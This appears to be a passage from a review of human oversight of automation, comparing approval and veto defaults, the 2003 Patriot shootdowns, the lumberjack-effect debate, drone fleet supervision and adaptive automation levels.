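The study supports using a preselected answer when an operator must confirm many similar judgements quickly. It gives weaker support for choosing approval over veto. Five minutes is too short to tell how well people would keep checking the software over a long shift if it were nearly always right.

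### Showing the automation's reasoning

Approvers might catch more errors if they could see how the software reached its proposal. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on this idea, found by screening 1,575 papers. The experiments compared different amounts of information about what the automation was doing and why. About half concerned military tasks, mainly drones and support for ground troops.

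Eight of the 17 based their displays on a model with three levels of information: what the automation is doing now, why it is doing it, and what it predicts will happen and with what certainty. For the hot engine, the first level might show that the software has diagnosed a failing pump. The second would add that the temperature is rising while the engine speed is steady. The third would show that the engine is predicted to reach its limit in ten minutes, and how far off that estimate could be.

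When people had to respond to the automation's proposals or supervise it, showing them more information tended to improve their situation awareness and performance without increasing their workload. The effects varied with the task, the type of automation and whether the information appeared within the main display. Two earlier reviews, each covering five experiments, had found that more information did not consistently help.

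Explanations can improve people's overall performance without helping them reject bad proposals. Suppose nine out of ten of the software's proposals are good, and people without explanations reject a fifth of the good ones. An explanation that persuaded them to accept everything would raise the share of correct decisions, even though they would no longer reject any bad proposals. A study of explanations for approvers therefore needs to report responses to good and bad proposals separately.

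An explanation is also easier to check if it includes evidence that could contradict it. For the failing pump, the screen could show the reading from a second temperature sensor. If that reading is normal, the operator has a reason to doubt the diagnosis. A fluent sentence about why pumps fail would not help the operator check whether this one is failing.

This matters for software based on vision-language models, which interpret images and text together and can describe a situation in plain language. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) built an assistant of this kind for drones that help rescuers decide which casualties or areas need attention first. The model interprets the mission and suggests actions, and separate flight software carries out approved tasks.

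Seven people monitored a simulated drone mission for about five minutes each with the standard screens and with the assistant. Afterwards, they rated both on scales from 1 to 5. With the assistant, average ratings fell from 2.29 to 1.43 for mental demand, from 2.43 to 1.43 for effort, and from 2.86 to 1.86 for frustration. They gave the assistant an average of 4.64 for reliability and predictability.

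The ratings suggest that these seven people found the task easier with help, though Saha and colleagues rightly call the results preliminary. If people used the assistant second, practice alone could explain some of the change. The experiment did not measure whether anyone made better decisions or noticed when the assistant was wrong. This makes the high trust score hard to interpret, since high trust is good only if the assistant was nearly always right. A useful next step would be to plant errors in the assistant's advice and count how many people reject them.

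### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The most serious failures of approval and veto involve weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot fires missiles from the ground at incoming missiles and aircraft. It is not an unmanned vehicle, but its crews had the same kind of job as an operator at step 3 or 4, because software classified what the radar detected and a person had a short time to overrule it.

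John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The semi-automatic mode corresponds to approval, because the system does not fire until an operator authorises it. The automatic mode corresponds to veto, because the system fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several reasons why they did not recognise the mistake:

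- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
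- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The crew's training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat, and not on spotting false alarms or the particular threats in Iraq.

The British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. More time would therefore have helped. But the minute the crew had was of limited use because they lacked evidence that could contradict what the screen showed. A veto window should be long enough for the operator to obtain such evidence, so designers have to choose its length and the information on the display together.

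The accounts differ on whether the crew had to approve launches or could only veto them. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests approval. Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's use of the automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board (2005) calls the operating procedure "largely automatic". The distinction may have made little difference in practice, because the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew that follows such training will approve the same launches that it would otherwise have failed to veto.

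After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired. They in effect added an approval step to a veto system by leaving it in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

The arrangement failed in early April, when radar interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a military investigation's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile. They were looking at the same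 wrong classification, so their judgments were not independent checks.

Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. This resembles the error that Olson and Sarter's pilots made most easily, agreeing to an action without realising how much the automation would then do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers that unfair because the evidence looked much clearer afterwards than it had at the time.

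The shootdowns also show how rare events make accurate software look much less reliable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But US batteries engaged only 11 targets. Nine were real missiles, and the other two, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. A crew taught that the system was nearly always right might have been thinking of the error rate per sortie, but the rate per engagement was what mattered when a target appeared on the screen.

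In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but the information did not reach the crews' training or procedures. He traces the crews' automation bias mainly to decisions by designers, trainers and commanders, and warns against putting too much blame on the operators.

There is still a good argument for keeping the automatic mode. In a heavy attack, people who had to approve each shot could be overwhelmed, and missiles would land before anyone approved a shot at them. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board judged its missile defence a substantial success, but objected that a procedure suited to heavy attacks was a poor match for a month in which friendly flights outnumbered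 enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

A drone operator may have more than a minute to veto a false engine alarm, and one who fails to do so usually loses only a flight. The Patriot crews' experience is more relevant when wrong classifications are rare, the operator has little independent evidence, and everyone has learned to trust the software. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

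## When the operator has no part in the task

The Patriot crews had about a minute to overrule their software, but some anomalies leave an operator no time to respond. Software then has to handle them alone, as at step 5. It also has to work alone when a vehicle is out of contact, or when one person has too many vehicles to check.

### When nobody can review the software in time

A person can take part in a task only if

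time available > delay in receiving the alert + time to notice and judge it + delay in sending a reply.

A drone flying at 20 metres a second that detects a power line 60 metres ahead has three seconds to avoid it. In Porat and colleagues' study of health displays, operators took five seconds on average to notice a fault that the screen had marked. The drone therefore has to act on its detection without waiting for an operator to agree. If its sensors could detect the line from 600 metres, it would have 30 seconds, which might be long enough for an operator to veto.

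The operator cannot review anything while the data link is down. Alerts that need approval go unanswered, and selections that the operator could have vetoed all stand. Losing the link therefore turns step 4 into step 5, whether or not the designers intended it. Underwater vehicles often work this way because radio waves travel only a short distance through seawater.

Engineers usually prepare for a lost link by giving the vehicle a fixed response, but this relies on an assessment they made before the mission. At Nogales, the lost-link procedure was for the aircraft to climb. This was based on the assumption that the engine was running, and nobody could correct that assumption after the link was lost.

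The number of vehicles matters because reviewing alerts takes time:

minutes of review per hour = vehicles × alerts per vehicle per hour × minutes per alert.

If each of 76 drones sent one alert per hour and each alert took one minute to handle, the operator would need 76 minutes in every hour. This limit is easier to relax than the other two, since a company could hire a second operator or reduce the number of alerts. When a company says that step 5 is the only option for a large fleet, it usually means the only option at that level of staffing.

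None of these reasons shows that the software is good at the task. A drone with three seconds to avoid a power line needs automatic detection even if the detector is mediocre, but a mediocre detector is also a reason to fly more slowly or keep away from power lines.

### An operator who could review but no longer does

If an operator at step 3 or 4 stops checking the software, it has much the same freedom as at step 5, but the operator could start checking again.

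People can stop reviewing proposals by leaving them unopened or accepting them without looking. In an experiment published in 2019, researchers from the University of Central Florida and the Air Force measured how often people left proposals unopened and how often they agreed with them. After about an hour of training, 131 students supervised four simulated aircraft for two hours.

The aircraft flew themselves and sent back images for two main tasks. In the easier task, the student counted green diamonds among other green symbols. In the harder one, the student checked whether the software had correctly marked the enemy tanks, which looked only slightly different from friendly ones. The software recommended an answer each time, and the student had 20 or 30 seconds to confirm or change it. The recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for about half the students and 60% of the time for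 the rest.

After 45 minutes, students in both groups began to leave more images unopened. Their agreement with the software showed no clear trend on the diamond task and fell on the tank task, especially among students with the less reliable software. The researchers had expected agreement to rise as the students tired. At the start, students tended to agree with the software more often than its accuracy justified. By the end they agreed less often than it justified, so they must have been rejecting some correct recommendations.

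Accuracy on the tank task also fell in the second hour, again more sharply with the less reliable software. It recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because students made a final effort when they could see on the map that the aircraft had nearly finished their routes. The researchers suggest that tired students stopped evaluating the software's advice because it had come to feel like an extra task.

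Fatigue does not always make people approve everything, though the experiment is a limited guide to long shifts. Each student received about 60 recommendations per task, of which roughly eight or 24 were wrong. An operator whose software made one mistake a month would have much less reason to keep checking. Agreement is also an imperfect measure because it does not distinguish someone who checks carefully and agrees from someone who clicks without looking. A control station could tell them apart by recording whether the operator opened the evidence first.

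### Why more automation might make failures worse

Many researchers worry that an operator who has no part in a task will be unable to take it over when the software fails. The argument has four steps:

1. While automation works, having more of it improves performance and reduces workload.
2. Having more of it also takes operators out of the work, so they know less about what is happening.
3. When the automation fails, they have to take over with that poorer knowledge.
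4. The more the automation was doing, the worse they will therefore perform after it fails.

Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, which Wickens (2021) sums up in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* as the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

Suppose software has been monitoring a drone's engine and adjusting the throttle for two hours. An operator who had been doing this by hand would know that the engine had run hot on every climb. An operator who had been busy with other aircraft would have to work this out after the software stopped.

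The second premise is uncertain, because an operator with less to do could use the spare time to watch the engine more closely. The third assumes that a person is the backup. If a simpler program takes over and lands the drone, the operator's poor knowledge of the engine may not matter. The argument also leaves out how often failures happen, and a system that handles failures badly may still be safer overall if it has very few of them.

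### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Wickens, Onnasch and two co-authors combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked one system as more automated than another if it did more of a given task, covered a later stage of the work, or covered more stages. This method fails when these criteria conflict. For example, it cannot rank software that detects faults without review against software that only suggests what to do about them, because the first has a higher level of automation but the second covers a later stage. None of the 18 experiments compared systems that conflicted in this way.

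For each experiment, they calculated the correlation between the systems' ranking by level of automation and their ranking by result, then averaged the correlations. A correlation of 1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means it showed no overall rise or fall.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
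| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after taking over from failed automation | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages are in the direction the argument predicts, since a negative figure for workload means people found the work easier. The evidence for better routine performance is strong. The results for awareness and workload were close to the threshold for statistical significance, even with a one-sided test, which makes that threshold easier to reach.

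The losses grew when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the level of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. The meta-analysis therefore recommends keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery from failures is a serious concern. It found no middle level of automation that kept the benefits without the losses.

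The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery. The method also records whether a difference was statistically significant but not how large it was, so a small significant loss counts as much as a large one. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment that made nearly the same comparison, between partial and full automation. With partial automation, the computer found and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task with partial than with full automation, which suggests that making the final decision kept them more alert.

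Detecting a hot engine and working out the cause are mostly analysis, so fully automating them may harm recovery less than letting software choose whether to turn back. But the experiments measured recovery after the automation had broken down completely and people had to do the task by hand. When detection software misses an overheating engine, nothing alerts the operator to take over, even though they would still have the skill to diagnose the problem.

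### Nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the lumberjack effect in realistic simulations of nuclear control rooms and did not find it. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four studies, most of them from the Halden research project in Norway.

The earliest study, from 1998, gave ambiguous results because it changed the scenario along with the automation. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of events. They found 17 probable cases and had an expert examine them, but concluded that the expected performance losses had not occurred. The study is fairly weak evidence because it searched for bad episodes more than it compared different degrees of automation.

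The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much a computer helped operators carry out written procedures. In one, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures when everything was normal. More automation did not affect their workload, awareness or how they dealt with failures. But they worked alone instead of in crews and could choose not to use the system. The slides also describe them inconsistently, as licensed operators in one place and mostly engineers in another.

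The last and most important study is the basis of *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Eight licensed crews worked in a full simulator under four conditions, from manual procedures to highly automated ones. The crews first tested a system of valves that relieves pressure in the plant. One valve stuck open, and the best response was to block it off by closing another. The stuck valve caused trouble again during a later disturbance and when the reactor shut down.

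With more automation, the crews' measured situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They were no slower or worse at handling the stuck valve, and their workload did not change.

### Did the control-room study test the right failure?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

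- A valve failed, but the software that supported the operators did not.
- The awareness measure asked which readings were important, and not what the readings currently were.
- Operators reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, and the paper gave this little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real loss.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

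In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios, which raised the estimated statistical power to 94%, and still found no effect on response time or performance. They also argued that their critics were holding them to a stricter standard, since the 2014 meta-analysis had counted some operator errors as signs of poor awareness. They later suggested that unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation could explain the operators' own reports.

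The extra data largely resolve the objection about the number of crews. The complaint about double standards is also fair, because researchers who count errors as evidence of poor awareness cannot then use poor awareness to explain those errors.

The objection about the valve is harder to answer. The experiment resembles a drone engine failure during which the alerts keep working, and good alerts should help with that. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the alerts are missing or wrong. The stuck valve stopped the automated procedure, so in one sense the automation failed too, but it did not mislead the crews or hide the problem from them.

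Both sets of results could therefore be correct. Automation may help people deal with a broken vehicle and still leave them poorly prepared for a failure of the automation itself. Jamieson and Skraaning's wider point also has some merit. Of the six experiments they listed with realistic tasks or experienced participants, only three, including two of their own, reported performance after a failure, and none of the three showed a loss from more automation. Three experiments are too few to rule out a loss, but they are a good reason not to assume that losses measured in students will be as large in trained crews.

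In a more direct test for unmanned vehicles, experienced operators would supervise a fleet for several shifts with fault detection that almost always worked. The researchers would then make the system miss an engine failure without warning the operators, and compare those who had been approving its alerts with those who had no role in approving them.

### Delivery fleets and the US rule

Drone delivery companies already come close to step 5 for much of the work. In Adams and colleagues' simulation, Wing pilots with an average of 76 drones in the air could do little except pause departures or order a landing.

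Manual control is not a realistic backup for such a fleet. Nobody can fly 76 drones at once, and a pilot who has never flown one by hand has no skill to lose. If a drone's automation fails, another automatic system has to bring it down safely. For faults in a single drone, this weakens the third premise of the lumberjack argument. It may be acceptable for the operator to learn of the fault only after the drone has landed.

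Faults that affect the whole fleet are harder for one person to handle than unrelated faults. If each drone has one serious fault in every 1,000 hours of flight, and the faults are unrelated, a person watching 76 drones will see one about every 13 hours. A faulty software update or an unexpected storm could affect all 76 within minutes. If the operator spent one minute on each drone, the last would wait more than an hour. A single command that stops the whole fleet would be much more useful than a separate veto for each aircraft, but the operator has to realise that it is needed. The Wing pilots had such a command, and several were still slow to respond correctly after a change in the weather that triggered no alert.

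Part 108, the US rule on flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, could make fleets like this more common. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects it to make routine flights possible for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics, if regulators get the safety arrangements right. Daleo (2026), in *The Great Drone Debate*, reports a conflict between these hopes and fears about safety.

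The rule is not yet in force. On 8 December 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA had missed Congress's deadline for the final version, which was still under federal review five months after its submission.

Under the rule, the flight coordinators overseeing aircraft would have a duty to intervene in what an aircraft does next. This duty does not require them to be able to check or dismiss the software's judgement that an engine is failing, so it is compatible with step 5 for both detection and assessment.

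If the system reports nothing to the coordinator, a coordinator who can order a landing has no reason to do so, even when a drone has been correcting for a weak motor all afternoon. For the coordinator to intervene in time, the software would have to report at least the problems it is handling by itself and any that are appearing on several aircraft at once.

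## Choosing a step for each task, and mixing steps

A drone three seconds from a power line has to act on its own detection, but for most anomalies designers can choose the step. They can choose separately for detection and assessment, and a step that suits one may not suit the other.

### Criteria for choosing

Parasuraman and colleagues intended their framework, published in 2000, as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Designers first consider how a proposed level of automation would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, skill and complacency, which means failing to check automation because it is usually right. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

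The order matters because accurate software can still leave operators unable to catch its errors. Software that explains 95% of engine faults correctly may rate well on reliability, but operators who never diagnose a fault themselves may not recognise the one explanation in 20 that is wrong. The framework has no rule for weighing one effect against another, such as how much operator awareness a designer may give up to reduce workload.

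A stricter design standard from the FAA allows designers to automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing the operator's involvement, awareness or performance. Taken literally, this would rule out steps 4 and 5 for almost any task, since both reduce the operator's involvement. The standard is easier to apply to a single aircraft than to a fleet of 76 drones, where nobody could be closely involved with each one.

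Cook and Smallman gave their experts four simpler criteria, adapted from the 2000 framework:

- whether the task requires long-term knowledge
- whether the rules for doing it depend on the context
- whether a person can focus on one issue at a time or must process a lot of data and several issues at once
- whether a failure would be serious, such as a death or injury, or minor

The criteria guided the experts' choices but were not tied to particular steps. The table applies them to the overheating engine.

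| Criterion | Noticing the heat among 15 aircraft | Finding the cause | Judging whether the mission is worth the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Little | A lot if the fault is unfamiliar | A lot |
| Dependence on context | Some, such as the air temperature | Considerable | Very high |
| Workload | Many readings at once | Several readings from one aircraft | One question at a time |
| Consequences of failure | Serious | Serious | Serious |
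| Suggested division | Mostly software | Software and operator | Mostly operator |

The consequences are serious in every column, so they do not help to distinguish the three tasks. Serious consequences are a reason to wait for a person if the main danger is a wrong action, but a reason not to wait if the main danger is a late response.

### A rule for unanswered alerts

Separating the harm of a late response from the harm of a wrong one helps in choosing between approval (step 3) and veto (step 4). The rule below applies to alerts that the operator never gets to. In this rule, *q* is the probability that a flagged item is real, *D* is the harm from delay on a real item, and *W* is the harm from acting on a false one.

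Under approval, an unanswered alert costs *D* if it is real and nothing if it is false, so the average cost is *qD*. Under veto, it costs *W* if it is false and nothing if it is real. The average cost is then (1 − *q*)*W*. Veto is cheaper when

*qD* > (1 − *q*)*W*, or equivalently *D* ÷ *W* > (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*.

| Share of unanswered alerts that are real | Veto is cheaper if delay costs more than |
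|---|---|
| 2% | 49 times as much as a wrong action |
| 10% | 9 times as much |
| 33% | Twice as much |
| 50% | The same |
| 90% | One-ninth as much |

The top row roughly matches the earlier alarm for rare faults, and the 33% row matches the filter that picked 12 readings out of 100.

Suppose a needless flight home costs $2,000, and delaying the response to a real engine fault raises the chance of losing the drone by ten percentage points. For a $1 million drone, that delay costs an average of $100,000, so veto is worthwhile if at least 2% of alerts are real. For a $12,000 drone, it costs an average of $1,200, so approval is better unless more than 62.5% of alerts are real. The calculation uses the loss added by the delay, which is usually much less than the price of the drone.

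Designers can also make veto worthwhile at a much lower cost of delay, either by filtering alerts or by choosing a milder automatic response. A filter could, for example, raise the share of real alerts from 2% to 33%. If the software instead throttled back rather than flying home, and a needless throttling cost $50, veto would be worthwhile at the 2% rate once delay cost $2,450. A milder response may prevent less damage, however, so *D* should include only the loss that it would avoid.

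### What the rule leaves out

The alerts an operator leaves unanswered are not a random sample. Operators who check alerts in the best order leave mostly false ones under approval and mostly real ones under veto, as in the earlier example of 24 alerts. Estimating *q* from the unanswered alerts would therefore tend to support whichever default was already in use. A fairer test would compare the total cost of all alerts under each default.

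The rule also assumes that the default does not affect how well people check the alerts they answer. Experiments comparing approval and veto have not settled whether it does.

A two-minute delay in responding to an engine alert may do no harm, but a 20-minute delay may lead to the loss of the aircraft, so the software's default could change with time. If an engine has 30 minutes left and the flight home takes 12, the software could wait for approval at first and turn the drone around only when the margin between the two became small. This would give the operator more time to respond, but it relies on the software's estimate of how long the engine will last.

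The combined harm of several mistakes may also differ from the sum of their separate harms. One needless flight home is a nuisance, but ten at once could block a landing site. The share of real alerts can change during a mission, and the better default may change with it. The rule doesn't cover faults that the software never flags. It also doesn't determine whether software should be allowed to take a particular action at all; for example, nobody should decide whether to allow automatic weapons release by assigning a value to each mistake.

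### Two ways to combine steps 2 and 4

The example of 100 out-of-range readings, five of them serious, shows how much the arrangement matters when detection and assessment are at different steps.

Suppose first that detection is at step 4 and assessment at step 2. The software selects 12 readings, including four of the serious ones, and keeps each one unless the operator dismisses it in time. For each one kept, the operator sees every explanation that fits the readings and chooses among them.

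With the steps reversed, the operator reviews all 100 alerts and decides which deserve attention. The software then proposes one explanation for each accepted alert, and that explanation stands unless the operator objects in time.

| | Detection at step 4, assessment at step 2 | Detection at step 2, assessment at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts the operator sees | 12 | 100 |
| Serious faults the operator never sees | 1 | 0 |
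| What the operator learns about a fault | All the explanations that fit | The explanation that the software prefers |
| Chance to dismiss a false alarm | Until time runs out | No deadline |
| Chance to correct a wrong explanation | No deadline | Until time runs out |
| Time needed by a careful operator | 14 minutes | 22 minutes |

The times are based on an assumed ten seconds to review an alert, three minutes to choose among explanations and one minute to check a proposed assessment. Better displays or harder faults would change them.

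An operator in the first arrangement knows a lot about a few aircraft and nothing about the serious fault that the filter left out. If this operator is too busy to veto anything, all 12 alerts go forward for assessment. The eight false alarms then take three minutes each instead of ten seconds, and the total rises from 14 minutes to 36. The operator can still recognise them as false, and avoid sending a healthy drone home, as long as the designers include "nothing is wrong" among the possible explanations.

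An operator in the reversed arrangement knows about every abnormal reading but may know little about its cause. Suppose the operator accepts the alert for the hot engine and then turns to another aircraft. The software attributes the heat to a faulty sensor, although the cooling pump is failing, and the time limit expires before the operator corrects the explanation. The software's assessments are also of little use during a busy period, because it cannot assess an alert until the operator has accepted it.

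For a large fleet with a good filter, the first arrangement seems better. Software compares the many readings, which leaves people time to think about unfamiliar faults that a diagnostic program may have no category for. The reverse could suit one or two expensive vehicles with well-understood faults, where a missed fault would be very costly and there are few enough alerts to review.

### The Air Force simulations

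Mixing steps may itself have a drawback. The US Air Force Research Laboratory studied this between 2008 and 2013 in simulations where one person supervised several drones. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises the results.

An early trial varied only the automation of route planning. People took longer at the high level of automation because they checked the software's imperfect suggestions.

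The next trial added a second task. When new imaging jobs arrived, participants allocated them to aircraft and then changed the aircraft's routes. Each of these two tasks had a low level of automation, at which participants made more of the selections by hand, and a high level, at which the software did many of the steps. The researchers tested all four combinations. On average, participants completed both tasks faster when the two levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. High automation also seemed to leave them more time to analyse images, which was their most frequent task.

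Participants reported fairly low workload in that trial, so the researchers repeated it with harder and more frequent tasks. Similar levels again gave better performance on several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode confusion, in which a person acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. Someone who has just used software that commits its own plan might, for example, wait for a second program to do the same when it won't proceed until they act. The Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to ready while the system was in automatic mode may have made this kind of mistake.

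The explanation is plausible, but Ruff and Calhoun seem to infer the confusion largely from the poorer performance, which could also come from the time it takes to switch between two ways of working, even for someone who knows what is automated. Their summary does not give the size of the differences, so it is hard to judge how much a designer should give up to avoid them.

In the same trial, high automation also led participants to miss a routing error that followed a series of correct routes. When the routing software was unreliable, people did better at the low level of automation, where they were more involved in the task. A later trial varied the reliability of both programs and made people inspect each route on the map. Again, the level of automation for one task could affect performance on others.

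None of these trials mixed levels for detecting and assessing anomalies, so applying their results to those tasks is an inference. It has some basis, because assessment starts from the result of detection much as routing started from the result of allocation, and in either pair an operator could forget which task needs approval. But allocation and routing are both planning tasks, and people did one straight after the other. Spotting a hot engine and working out the cause are less alike, which might make them harder to confuse.

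It is also unclear what counts as the same level for different tasks. Ruff and Calhoun ask whether offering alternatives for allocation is equivalent to offering them for routing. Step 2 has the same problem, since reviewing 100 alerts is very different from comparing three explanations of one fault.

### A mixed design for uncrewed boats

More recent work on naval surveillance favours mixing levels, though on weaker evidence. In *Designing by Degree* (2026), van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO built two interfaces for supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats. In one, the software proposed tasks for the operator to choose from. In the other, it generated and carried out tasks to meet the operator's goals, and the operator could intervene only afterwards. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that became more urgent, and neither interface was better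 in every situation.

The team then built a mixed version. The software gathers and interprets information with little supervision, and the operator can call up the detailed data to check it. For decisions, the software ranks possible actions and the operator can overrule the ranking. The software carries out routine manoeuvres automatically but involves the operator before any safety-critical action. Two further experts preferred different levels of automation for different stages.

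Four experts are too few to establish that mixed levels work better, and van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated the design's claimed benefits. They also list mode confusion as a disadvantage, and one of their labels could contribute to it. They call the setting for safety-critical actions "human-approved execution", but it also lets the software act when a visible countdown expires. An operator who relied on the name could believe that not responding would stop an action, when it would allow it.

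The experts on unmanned systems who worked with Cook and Smallman also wanted different steps for different tasks. The Air Force results are a good reason to avoid small differences between steps that bring little benefit, but they are not strong enough to justify using the same step for detection and assessment when the software is much better at one than the other. Where the steps differ, the display could show beside each item what will happen if the operator does nothing, such as "waiting for approval" or "takes effect in 25 seconds".

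### Levels that change during a mission

Cook and Smallman told their experts to treat future divisions of work as flexible. Researchers call automation *adaptive* if the system changes its own level and *adaptable* if the operator changes it. An adaptive system can respond to a critical event, the operator's performance, physical signs of workload, a model's prediction of when the operator will struggle, or a combination of these.

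*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes an experiment that used performance as the trigger. Sixteen people each ran 12 five-minute missions with a simulated drone and a ground robot. They identified targets in the drone's images, dealt with obstacles in the robot's path, answered radio messages and watched for icons that moved on a map.

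In the manual condition, people identified targets themselves throughout. In the static condition, software always took over this task halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over halfway through only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements by then.

| Condition | Icon movements noticed in the second half | Awareness questions answered correctly in the second half | Workload rating out of 100 |
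|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 22.6% | 29.7% | 42.5 |
| Static automation | 42.9% | 58.2% | 32.5 |
| Adaptive automation | 57.8% | 65.6% | 23.8 |

Static and adaptive automation both did better than manual control on all three measures. Adaptive automation was significantly better than static automation for icon movements and workload. The researchers concluded that help works best when people get it only as needed.

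That conclusion fits poorly with what the participants experienced. The software took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same halfway point as in the static ones. The two conditions were therefore almost identical, and withholding help in four missions cannot explain such a large difference. The results support automating target identification for busy people, but they are poor evidence for adapting the level to each person.

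The Air Force trials adjusted the level of automation for image analysis according to people's performance on five kinds of task. People did better with an adjustable level than with a fixed one, and preferred it. However, the level went up more often than it came down. Software help improved people's results at the higher levels, which made it harder to meet the conditions for returning to a lower one. A revised version that relaxed those conditions kept people at lower levels and still improved speed and accuracy compared with a fixed level.

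A further trial with 24 people tested whether the timing of changes in the level of automation mattered. The level changed with performance for one group and at set times for the other. The groups did not differ significantly. The changes themselves may have kept people attentive, in which case measuring performance added little. But the trial was small, and it did not isolate the effect of timing because the first group also had more changes. Ruff and Calhoun recommend a follow-up in which each person in one group gets the same changes as a partner in the other.

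Automatically changing from approval to veto could be dangerous for fault alerts, a risk these trials did not test. Suppose nine alerts are waiting when the system detects that the operator is overloaded and switches to veto with a 30-second limit. If the new rule applies to alerts already on the list, all nine will take effect within 30 seconds, when the operator is least able to check them. A safer system would apply the change only to new alerts, or at least warn the operator which old ones it affected.

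### Who should change the level

A computer can suggest a change in automation instead of imposing it. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, compared the two approaches with 40 people who had no experience of the simulated air traffic control task. They also monitored a gauge, and their performance on it was used to measure workload and trigger changes. While the main task was automated, people did it better if the computer had suggested the change than if it had imposed it. They also did better when automation gathered information than when it made decisions. Clamann had expected answering suggestions to interfere with more demanding kinds of thinking, but found no evidence of this.

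The Air Force researchers also let people set the level for image analysis whenever they liked. Compared with automatic changes of level, this slightly improved performance on a separate change-detection task but slightly slowed image analysis. Managing the level seems to keep people alert while adding some work.

In the same trial, strongly extraverted people tended to choose the highest level, at which the software acted on its recommendation unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people tended to choose a middle level that required their consent. Ruff and Calhoun describe the correlation as very strong but do not give the number of participants, and an earlier personality trial in the series had only 12. Strong correlations can easily arise by chance when groups are small and several personality traits are compared. The result is no basis for selecting operators, but it suggests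 that people may prefer the veto level for reasons that have little to do with whether it suits the task.

Operators also need to know when a change of level would help. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), people searched a mock disaster site with a ground robot while working on a separate puzzle. They could switch at any time between driving the robot and letting it follow a planned route. In one of their two trials, the screen showed scores for signs of human activity, radiation and interference with the robot's navigation sensor, and a sound alerted them to rising scores.

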